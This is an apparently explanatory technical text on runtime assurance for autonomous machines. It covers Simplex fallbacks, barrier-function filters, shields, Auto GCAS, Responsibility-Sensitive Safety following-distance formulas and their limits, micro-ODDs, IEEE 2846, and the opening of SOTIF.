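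*A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common alternative that requires no prediction. Engineers work out how far the state can move in one cycle under the worst command, shrink the recoverable set by that amount, and have the system switch to the fallback whenever the state leaves the smaller set. For this car the margin is about 2.8 metres. The check is simpler, but the fallback would take over even when the main controller was already braking correctly.

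### The fallback sets the size of the envelope

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback, so engineers who choose a fallback also choose the envelope. The table shows how much clear road the car needs with each of four fallbacks. The last one steers around the obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

| Fallback | Needed at 20 m/s | Needed at 5 m/s |
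|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 100 m | 6.3 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 2.5 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 25 m | 1.6 m |
| Steer around | 18 m | 4.5 m |

A fallback that brakes gently would be more comfortable for passengers, but the decision module would have to take control 100 metres away. Harder braking lets the main controller keep control for longer, but engineers can count only on the braking that the road reliably allows.

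Steering needs the least room at high speed, but it leaves the car travelling at 20 metres per second in the next lane, so it is a valid fallback only if that lane stays clear long enough. In general, a recovery has to end in a *backup set*, a set of states that engineers already know are safe indefinitely, such as being parked off the road.

A backup set can be small and easy to find. Hobbs and colleagues use one to avoid computing the full recoverable set in advance, which is often impossible for machines with many variables. In each cycle, the software simulates the fallback from the predicted state, and accepts the main controller's command if the simulated machine hits nothing and ends in the backup set. This method is also easier to adapt to a changing environment, since engineers only have to update the simulation. However, the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the recovery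 gets longer.

If the software checks every recovery plan in this way, engineers no longer have to verify the fallback itself. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) for a design that treats both controllers as black boxes. If the fallback produces a bad plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

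### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex gives the main controller full control until the moment it takes all of it away. A filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes gradually. The function is the safety margin *h* from the earlier sections, and the filter allows only commands *u* that satisfy

∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function that engineers choose, with α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more slowly as the system nears the boundary. At the boundary the margin must not shrink at all, which is Nagumo's condition from the previous section.

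The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, with γ a constant. For the braking car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, and braking at a rate *a* changes *h* at the rate −*v* + *va*/*b*. While the car is moving, the condition becomes

*a* ≥ *b*(1 − γ*h*/*v*).

Suppose *b* is 5, γ is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. At 80 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 40 and the car may accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. At 60 metres it may coast but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 or more, and at 40 metres, where the margin is zero, it must brake at the full 5.

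The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₍des₎‖² subject to the barrier condition,

where *u*₍des₎ is the command that the main controller wants. If that command satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the nearest command that does. When the main controller wants to coast at 50 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5. Simplex would let the car coast until it was about 40 metres away and then brake at 5. With γ set to 2, the filter would also allow coasting at 50 metres, so a larger γ gives the main controller more freedom in exchange for a later, harsher intervention.

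The filter can search all available commands, so its envelope does not depend on one predefined fallback. But engineers must prove that every state in the envelope has at least one command that meets the condition. There may be no such command when constraints conflict. For example, if an obstacle ahead requires braking at 5 or more, and a lorry close behind makes anything above 3 dangerous, the optimisation has no solution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is quick to solve when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but that for other machines it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish in time.

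### Shields for discrete choices

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as turning left, waiting or changing lanes. Computer scientists often call the software that guards such a controller a *shield*. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes shields as correcting wrong outputs from unverified components while the system runs. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use shields during training, so that a system learning by trial and error never tries dangerous actions.

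A delivery cart moves along a corridor divided into cells, and its speed is the number of cells it moves per step. At each step, the software raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and then the cart moves at the new speed. A cart at speed *s* that slows at every step covers *s*(*s* − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so it needs at least that many free cells ahead.

Suppose the cart has speed 2 and five free cells ahead. Speeding up would move it three cells and leave two, but a cart at speed 3 needs three cells to stop, so the shield blocks this action. The shield allows the cart to hold its speed, which leaves three cells when it needs one to stop, or to slow down, which leaves four when it needs none.

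A shield is *maximally permissive* if it blocks an action only when no strategy could guarantee safety afterwards. A shield that forced this cart to slow down would also be safe, but it would unnecessarily prevent the cart from holding its speed. To build a maximally permissive shield, software works backwards from the crash states, as in the previous section, and marks every state from which no sequence of actions avoids a crash. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to unmarked states. If a pedestrian can also move, the shield must block an action if any of the pedestrian's possible moves could lead to a marked state.

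For a safety requirement on a finite, fully observed model, this procedure always gives a single most permissive shield, but it is the most permissive only for that model. If the engineers rounded distances down to whole cells, for example, the shield will block some actions that are safe in the real corridor. This shield is also fixed in advance, whereas newer ones can change when the safety requirement does.

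*Run-time enforcement* extends the idea to the timing of commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer that can suppress or delay a command, or insert its own, including between the controller's regular ticks. In the paper's example, a car with adaptive cruise control must stay more than 10 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h. The rear car starts 95 metres behind at 36 km/h, and its faulty controller accelerates until the gap falls below the limit.

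The enforcer delays the first acceleration command from 1 second to 1.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds it inserts a command to hold the speed, and at 9 seconds it suppresses another acceleration. Finally, at about 10.67 seconds, it inserts a command to slow down, and the gap stays above 10 metres.

This enforcer is far from maximally permissive. It delayed the first command because its rules forbid acceleration at gaps below 100 metres, even though the car in front was faster and the gap was growing. How much the enforcer permits depends on thresholds that somebody wrote into the rules, although its guarantee comes from the mathematics.

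### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this approach to US fighter aircraft, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or orientation. According to the military news site DefenceTalk, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004 that killed 24 people.

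Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path, with a buffer added, would touch the ground, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5g. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

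By autumn 2010, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had completed 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. It entered service in 2014 and was on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated account by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into the ground.

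Counting saves requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

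The hardest design constraint was avoiding nuisance activations. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off.

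To find out how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and begin a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided to count an activation as nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the ground.

At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, and that distance has to allow for every error in the map, the navigation and the predicted manoeuvre. A more cautious system would have activated earlier, but pilots might then have flown without it. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

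### A standard for run-time assurance

Drone makers have a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It replaced a 2017 version and is still current. The Japanese Standards Association lists it in the contents of ASTM's 2026 volume.

F3269-21 offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing at design time that a complex function is safe. It sets requirements for an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and for determining the safe boundaries. Its appendices include worked examples of ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. The 2021 version also makes it easier to upgrade the complex function after certification, with few changes to the approval. Each component must still meet the assurance level that a separate safety assessment demands, so developers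 still have to prove the recovery function and its boundary.

### Combining fallbacks

Several fallbacks can give the main controller more room than any one of them alone, because the union of their recoverable sets is also an envelope, as the previous section explained. The decision module accepts a command if at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state. In the table above, a car that can either brake at 5 metres per second squared or steer around the obstacle needs 18 metres at 20 metres per second, by steering, and 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second, by braking. The software must record which fallback passed the check.

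Uncertain conditions shrink the envelope instead. If the road may be wet or dry during the recovery, a fallback must work in both cases, so engineers take the intersection of its recoverable sets for wet and dry roads. Jäger and colleagues use both operations in a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. They computed a recoverable set in advance for each fallback and each range of path curvature. During operation, the robot intersects only the sets for the curvatures just ahead, which gives a larger envelope than covering every possible bend.

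Their two fallbacks follow the path at 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. The researchers simulated 1,000 runs with each fallback alone and 1,000 with both, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Before a fallback took over, the robot strayed at most 0.60 metres with the slower one, 0.66 metres with the faster one and 0.71 metres with both. It did not stray more than 1 metre in any run.

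The physical robot had wheel slip and delays that the model left out, and checking only the next control step no longer kept it within the limit. When the check extended half a second ahead, the robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in all 86 interventions that used a single fallback. With both fallbacks available, it exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the single-fallback envelopes had been conservative enough to mask errors in the model. Extending the check to 0.75 seconds kept the robot below 0.69 metres in every arrangement, but made interventions earlier.

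The union works only if each fallback protects against every hazard. A manoeuvre that avoids the ground cannot be combined in this way with one that avoids nearby aircraft, because climbing away from the ground may cause a collision in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated systems, which look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both constraints but are expensive to develop. They also describe modular systems, which deal with the most urgent threat first and so may avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone.

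### Bad data, nowhere to stop, and chatter

A verified decision module can still act on wrong data. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. If the braking car's sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the module does not intervene until the obstacle is actually 35 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared then hits it at about 7 metres per second.

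Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from each measurement, use independent sensors for the monitor, and check that incoming data are plausible. An error of known size then only makes the monitor somewhat more restrictive, but no such margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether. Auto GCAS has an easier task because terrain does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it. It also disables itself when a system it depends on fails, which prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. The monitoring software can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and fallback run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash can break it.

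Some machines cannot stop safely. An aeroplane that stops flying falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. The usual backup set for such machines therefore consists of states in which they keep moving. Aeroplanes can circle in clear airspace, and spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays away from other craft without using fuel. Circling is safe only while the aeroplane has fuel, so the guarantee has a time limit unless the recovery also includes a landing. A car may have to drive to the hard shoulder, which takes longer to simulate than stopping and relies on sensing throughout.

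When a machine operates near the boundary, the two controllers may take over from each other many times a second, a problem engineers call *chatter*. It wears out the machinery and makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier-function filters as a remedy because the filters' corrections vary smoothly, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' own faults, since small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because a filter with smooth equations may still chatter when the sensors are noisy and a computer updates the command in steps.

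Engineers can reduce chatter in Simplex by making it harder for the main controller to regain control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger and colleagues have the decision module switch back only when the system is both safe and stable. The fallback must first bring the robot into a smaller region around the path. They tested three sizes for that region in simulation and found no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to its path. However, waiting longer to switch back reduces the time that the better-performing main controller is in charge.

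Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt switches, but the blended command may be unsafe even when both originals are safe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the post.

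## Safe-distance rules for cars and the physics they leave out, 2017 to 2026

The braking examples so far assumed a stationary obstacle. In traffic the obstacle is usually another car, whose driver may brake, swerve or cut in. If engineers assumed the worst case, that the driver may do anything physically possible, almost no state in ordinary driving would count as safe. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others ahead, behind and on both sides, could be hit whatever it did.

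Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to rule out absolute safety as a goal, since a car that avoided every such position would have to stay in the parking lot. The three worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that Intel bought that year. They proposed a weaker guarantee, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, provided that other road users keep within stated limits. If they break those limits, the car may still be in a crash.

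### Five rules and a following distance

RSS interprets the legal duty of care, under which drivers must allow for the reasonable mistakes of others but not for everything others might do. Its five rules are common sense: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define these rules mathematically so that engineers can prove that a car's decisions obey them. They wanted a proof because showing safety statistically would, they estimated, take 30 billion miles of test driving, which would have to start over after every change to the planning software.

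The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the following car and *v*₂ that of the car ahead. The response time ρ is how long the follower takes to start braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate in the meantime. The follower is sure that it can brake at *b* or harder, and it assumes that the lead car will brake no harder than *B*.

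Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ρ | Travel during the response time at the original speed | 15.0 m |
| *a*ρ²/2 | Extra travel if the follower is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* | Follower's braking distance from the higher speed | 120.1 m |
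| *v*₂²/2*B* | Lead car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 56.25 m |

The result is about 79 metres. For cars approaching each other head-on, the formula adds their stopping distances because both have to brake.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires a *proper response*. During the response time, the follower may accelerate at up to *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous episode begins at a safe gap, and the formula guarantees that it ends without a collision, either at a safe gap or at a standstill, so the next episode also begins safely. The proper response corresponds to the fallback in Simplex, and the safe gaps correspond to its recoverable states.

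The car can apply the rule to each vehicle around it separately and obey the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. This works only because RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Such a requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front, and the software would then have to consider all the vehicles together.

### One distance for every road

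If the follower can be sure of braking at only 1 metre per second squared, as on ice, its braking distance rises from 120 to about 480 metres and the minimum gap rises from 79 to about 440 metres. The lead car's braking distance stays at 56 metres because its tyres may be on a clear patch. Koopman and colleagues computed a similar figure, more than half a kilometre at 25 metres per second, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface.

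A developer who wanted one envelope for all weathers would have to use the 440 metres everywhere. At 30 metres per second, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,280 cars an hour with 79-metre gaps and about 240 with 440-metre gaps. Human drivers would also move into the longer gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. It could keep a 79-metre gap under the icy assumption only if it and the car ahead slowed to about 42 km/h. A fixed two-second gap is 60 metres at 30 metres per second, which is too short for a car that can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared and longer than necessary for one that can be relied on to brake at 6.

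The assumption about the lead car's braking involves the same trade-off. If the follower assumes that the lead car can stop instantly, the last term is zero and the gap grows from 79 to 135 metres. If it assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and the lead car brakes at 10, a follower at the 79-metre gap can hit it at over 9 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower cannot know the true value, and argue that regulators should set the assumed value because it determines what drivers may assume about one another.

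### A collision partway through braking

The formula compares where the two cars stop. Koopman and colleagues found cases in which the cars collide while both are still moving, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's. This can happen when the follower has better brakes than the lead car.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second can reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared. It approaches a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, whose brakes or road surface limit it to braking at 2 metres per second squared. The slower vehicle needs 56 metres to stop and the car needs 75, so the original formula requires a gap of only 19 metres. But if the gap is 20 metres when the slower vehicle begins to brake, the car hits it 1.3 seconds later at a closing speed of 12 metres per second.

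The correction adds up how much the gap shrinks until the two speeds are equal, which is when the cars are closest. During the response time the gap shrinks by

(*v*₁ − *v*₂)ρ + (*a* + *B*)ρ²/2,

which is 8 metres here. The follower is then faster by *u* = *v*₁ − *v*₂ + (*a* + *B*)ρ, or 17 metres per second, and while both cars brake the gap shrinks by a further

*u*²/2(*b* − *B*),

or 24 metres. The follower therefore needs 32 metres. Koopman and colleagues take the larger of this sum and the original distance, whenever the follower is still faster after the response time and can brake harder than the car ahead.

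The original proof is correct because it assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, but that assumption appears in the middle of the proof rather than in the formula, where an engineer would see it. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) noted in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that Mobileye's proofs were done by hand, and found several inconsistencies when they wrote out the definitions formally. None of the nine automatic verification tools they listed could express the problem.

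In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Their version states the condition *b* < *B* at the top. They also derived monitors that compare successive measurements with the verified model while the car drives, because the proof does not cover what the car is doing if the measurements do not fit the model.

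### Slopes, bends and other people's brakes

Friction, slope and road curvature do not appear in the RSS formula, so engineers have to account for them in *b* and *B*. The friction between tyre and road is at most μ times the force pressing the car onto the surface, where μ is the *coefficient of friction*. On a flat road this allows braking at μ*g*, with *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. On a downhill slope of angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, which leaves

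*b* = *g*(μ cos θ − sin θ).

The icy road above, with *b* at 1, has a μ of about 0.1. On a 10 per cent downhill grade, gravity cancels that friction, so the car cannot slow down and no following distance is long enough.

A car cannot brake as hard in a bend because its tyres use some of their friction to turn. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can supply 5 in total, only 4 remains for braking, because turning and braking combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. Entering this bend raises the minimum gap from 55 metres to 79.

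Most cars cannot brake harder than about 1*g*, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. Owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres, and the coefficient of friction can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous safety proof would require restricting the tyres that other people may use. The following car may also brake less effectively than expected because its brakes are worn, overheated or wet from a puddle. Average road friction is not enough to determine a safe distance, because a lead car can brake hard on cleared tyre tracks in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

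Some events break the assumptions outright. A boulder may fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brake could. In the worst case Koopman and colleagues describe, both cars enter a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The lead car slides through the bottom and up the far side, then slides back down and meets the follower, which is also sliding. The follower had left a large gap, but RSS had treated the lead car's movement away from it as permanent. (RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, but by that stage neither can brake.)

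### Splitting the context into small regions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many *micro-ODDs*, each with its own limits on friction, slope, braking and other relevant conditions. Engineers use RSS to prove a safe distance for the worst case in each micro-ODD, and the car switches distances as conditions change. The table applies the idea to the two cars at 30 metres per second, with invented but plausible limits.

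| Micro-ODD | Own braking, at least | Lead car's braking, at most | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Wet road | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 106 m |
| Patches of ice | 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 440 m |

A single envelope for the whole domain would require a gap of at least 440 metres. With the four regions, every gap between 39 and 440 metres on a dry road is also known to be safe. Those gaps were already safe, but the developer could not show it while the proof also had to cover ice. Each region also gives the developer a physical test to run at the worst case the calculation allows.

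Koopman and colleagues would split a region only if the split allows a much shorter gap in a common situation. A dry, flat, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph might justify its own region, while a single cautious region could cover all icy hills. The car must also be able to tell the regions apart, which may require tapping its brakes occasionally to check their performance. A developer could begin with a vehicle limited to less than 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster regions as engineers validate them. If events force the car out of its declared domain, it enters a defensive region, where it would usually try to stop.

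Koopman and colleagues keep probability out of the distance formula. They argue that feeding statistical distributions through it could negate much of the benefit of a proof, and that a "worst case" which is only probably the worst hides the problem. The car uses probability only to judge which region it is in, and can draw on weather reports, maps and prior beliefs to do so. If a ball rolls into the street, a child is much more likely to follow, so the car should switch to a region with a very low speed. When the temperature is near freezing, it should expect ice on a bridge before its sensors detect any.

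Mistaking patchy ice for a wet road is more dangerous than mistaking a dry road for patchy ice, which only irritates the drivers behind. A car that takes patchy ice for a wet road will follow at 60 metres, and if the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a clear patch, the follower can hit it at about 99 km/h. Suppose the car makes this mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the car ahead brakes hard on one such occasion in a thousand. The result is one crash per 10 million hours, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted fewer than one death per billion hours. The proof for wet roads does not help close that gap, which would require better recognition of ice.

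Switching regions is risky even when the car recognises both correctly. A car following at 60 metres on a wet road is inside the wet-road envelope, but it is far outside the envelope for patchy ice as soon as the ice begins, so it has to open the gap or slow down beforehand. A 60-metre gap is enough on the ice only if both cars have slowed to about 10 metres per second, and slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 200 metres. Koopman and colleagues therefore recommend switching early, but they left the mathematics of managing the transitions to future work.

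### A risk threshold for uncertain perception

Even in the right region, the car has to measure the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, put probability where Koopman and colleagues did not want it, in the inputs to RSS. They use "envelope" for the space that the car must keep clear, so a larger envelope is a stricter one. The developer chooses a risk threshold, and the method finds an envelope such that

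P(true envelope > applied envelope) ≤ risk threshold.

The true envelope is the one the car would compute if it could observe everything perfectly.

In the 79-metre example, suppose the sensors measure the lead car's speed as 30 metres per second, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 1 metre per second. If the lead car is slower than measured, it will stop in a shorter distance and the follower will need more room. A risk threshold of 1 per cent then requires a gap of 88 metres, and a threshold of one in a million requires 96. With a standard error of 3 metres per second, the two gaps become 102 and 120 metres. More accurate sensors therefore let the car follow more closely at the same level of risk.

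Bernhard and colleagues compared the method with several other safety architectures in a simulated highway merge and found that developers could adjust safety and performance by changing the threshold. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2021) had earlier described a way to limit the risk of violating an envelope when other drivers' behavior is uncertain.

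The objection from Koopman and colleagues still applies here, because a one-in-a-million threshold depends on the far tail of the error distribution, where developers have the least data. But a fixed bound on the error depends on the same data and doesn't show how often the error might exceed it, so stating a probability seems better than leaving it out.

Such a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the car ahead, and *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS then cannot guarantee even its first rule. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses missed detections with a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe region from one new measurement, based on the region's position relative to the robot. It uses this function to bound how far the robot can travel safely with high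 probability. If a sensor detects an obstacle nine times in ten and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all six of six measurements is one in a million. But if low sun causes the first miss, it will probably cause the next five too.

### What IEEE 2846 standardised

Mobileye hoped RSS would become an industry standard. When the engineering association IEEE set up a working group on how automated vehicles make decisions, Intel offered RSS as the starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Jack Weast, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis with Koopman, chaired the group. Mobileye's *Responsibility sensitive safety gains traction worldwide* gives the project's working title as "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making".

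For a set of scenarios, IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that any safety model must take into account. Developers can use RSS or any other model that meets this requirement. The scope statement in IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* excludes errors of perception and prediction, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

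Developers still had to find numbers for the assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recorded traffic to derive limits on how road users move in four scenarios, choosing values with a measurable rate of occurrence. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, covers how to select such values, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate the choice. IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment to IEEE 2846, added lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. None of these documents contains the regulation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for, which would fix a value for the hardest braking a driver may expect.

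Other recent work changes the inputs to RSS or uses it for new purposes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that run some driving functions on remote computers. Delay matters for these cars because each extra tenth of a second before braking adds nearly 5 metres to the gap in the 79-metre example. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with a version based on physical limits, because the originals are intentionally conservative and would class too many avoidable crashes as unavoidable.

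*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in words, to set the friction in an RSS-based envelope. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface in the front-camera image as dry, wet or snowy. It also labels the weather and light, which the software uses to estimate how reliably the car can see ahead. Lower friction reduces the permitted braking and steering together, as in the bend above, and poor visibility lengthens the following distance. A separate controller, running 20 times a second, drives the car within these limits.

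In simulation, the car completed all its trials across a range of weather and lighting. It outperformed both a conventional controller and one in which a vision-language model tuned the driving but not the safety limits. The labels work much like micro-ODDs and carry the same risk. Yang and colleagues took them from the conditions available in their simulator, adding snow by hand. Every test scene therefore had a correct label, but a real road covered in spilled oil would have none.

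### The dispute over proof

Manheim's *Proveably safe self driving cars* (2024) uses RSS to argue that engineers can prove useful things about AI in the physical world. Manheim proposes building the proof in layers. Verified software runs the car, engineers establish failure rates for the sensors, and simple, verified code stops the neural network that drives from breaking the RSS rules. The proof would show that the car will not cause a crash if Newtonian physics is correct and the other assumptions hold, so nobody has to prove the physics itself.

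The post's first version said that such cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter named Oliver objected that the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, or the software might misread the lane layout. He thought RSS describes a toy world and that the hard part is extending it to real streets. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added a list of exceptions. Another commenter doubted that simple code could guard a neural network, arguing that either the code would restrict the car too much for it to drive well, or nobody could prove that the actions it allowed were safe. The 440-metre gap illustrates the first problem, and the 60-metre gap on misjudged ice illustrates the second.

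The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich made a more general objection in the same discussion. Engineers can quantify *aleatoric* uncertainty, the random variation within familiar conditions, and Dietterich considers that problem solved. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance, including ignorance of things the system has never encountered. A car can respond cautiously to something new only if its internal representation distinguishes it from familiar things, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee such a representation. The car must also predict how toddlers, deer and riders of newly invented scooters will move. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved," Dietterich concluded, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of what one does not know.

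Manheim accepted this as a general claim but denied that it undermines the narrower aim of designing cars that do not cause accidents. Programmers can prove that software contains no buffer overflows (a common security flaw), and the proof is useful even though a criminal may still trick an employee into revealing a password. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the tricked employee is outside the program, whereas a car that fails to recognise a child on an unfamiliar kind of scooter itself hits the child, and most people would say the car caused that crash.

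Dietterich did not reject conditional proofs. He suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim added the phrase to the title. By that measure, the machine-checked version of RSS is progress because it states its conditions, and micro-ODDs are progress because they replace one broad assumption about roads with several narrower ones. Work on perception can also reduce the assumptions. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and colleagues had shown how to bound the uncertainty in a neural network's output and give a statistical guarantee of how well a given network stays within those bounds. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

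Mobileye no longer relies on rules alone. AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* describes a later paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three colleagues that sets two requirements. The car must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must take no unreasonable risks, with the company that provides the system disclosing which risks it counts as unreasonable. The first requirement is statistical, so a proof about following distances cannot show that a car meets it.

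To keep that statistical work manageable, the original RSS paper proposed that at least two independent sensing systems detect every object, and estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate perception. If each system misses something dangerous about once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a tenth of one system's misses come from fog or glare that also blinds the other, both will fail together about once in 300,000 hours.

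## The SOTIF standard and the aim of enlarging the known-safe area, 2017 to 2026

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronic systems, covers faults, such as a failed chip or a program that departs from its specification. It assumes that a system without faults is safe, which is less reasonable for a system that has to work out what is in front of it. In fog, for example, a camera can produce a grey image in which the software finds no car, even though neither is faulty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that engineers recognised this gap while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. This led to a companion standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

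### Hazardous without a fault

The international standards body ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*. A functional insufficiency may be a technical limit, such as a sensor's range, or a gap in the specification. For example, if the specification omits an unusual road sign, the car can drive past the sign without responding to it, even though the software works exactly as specified.

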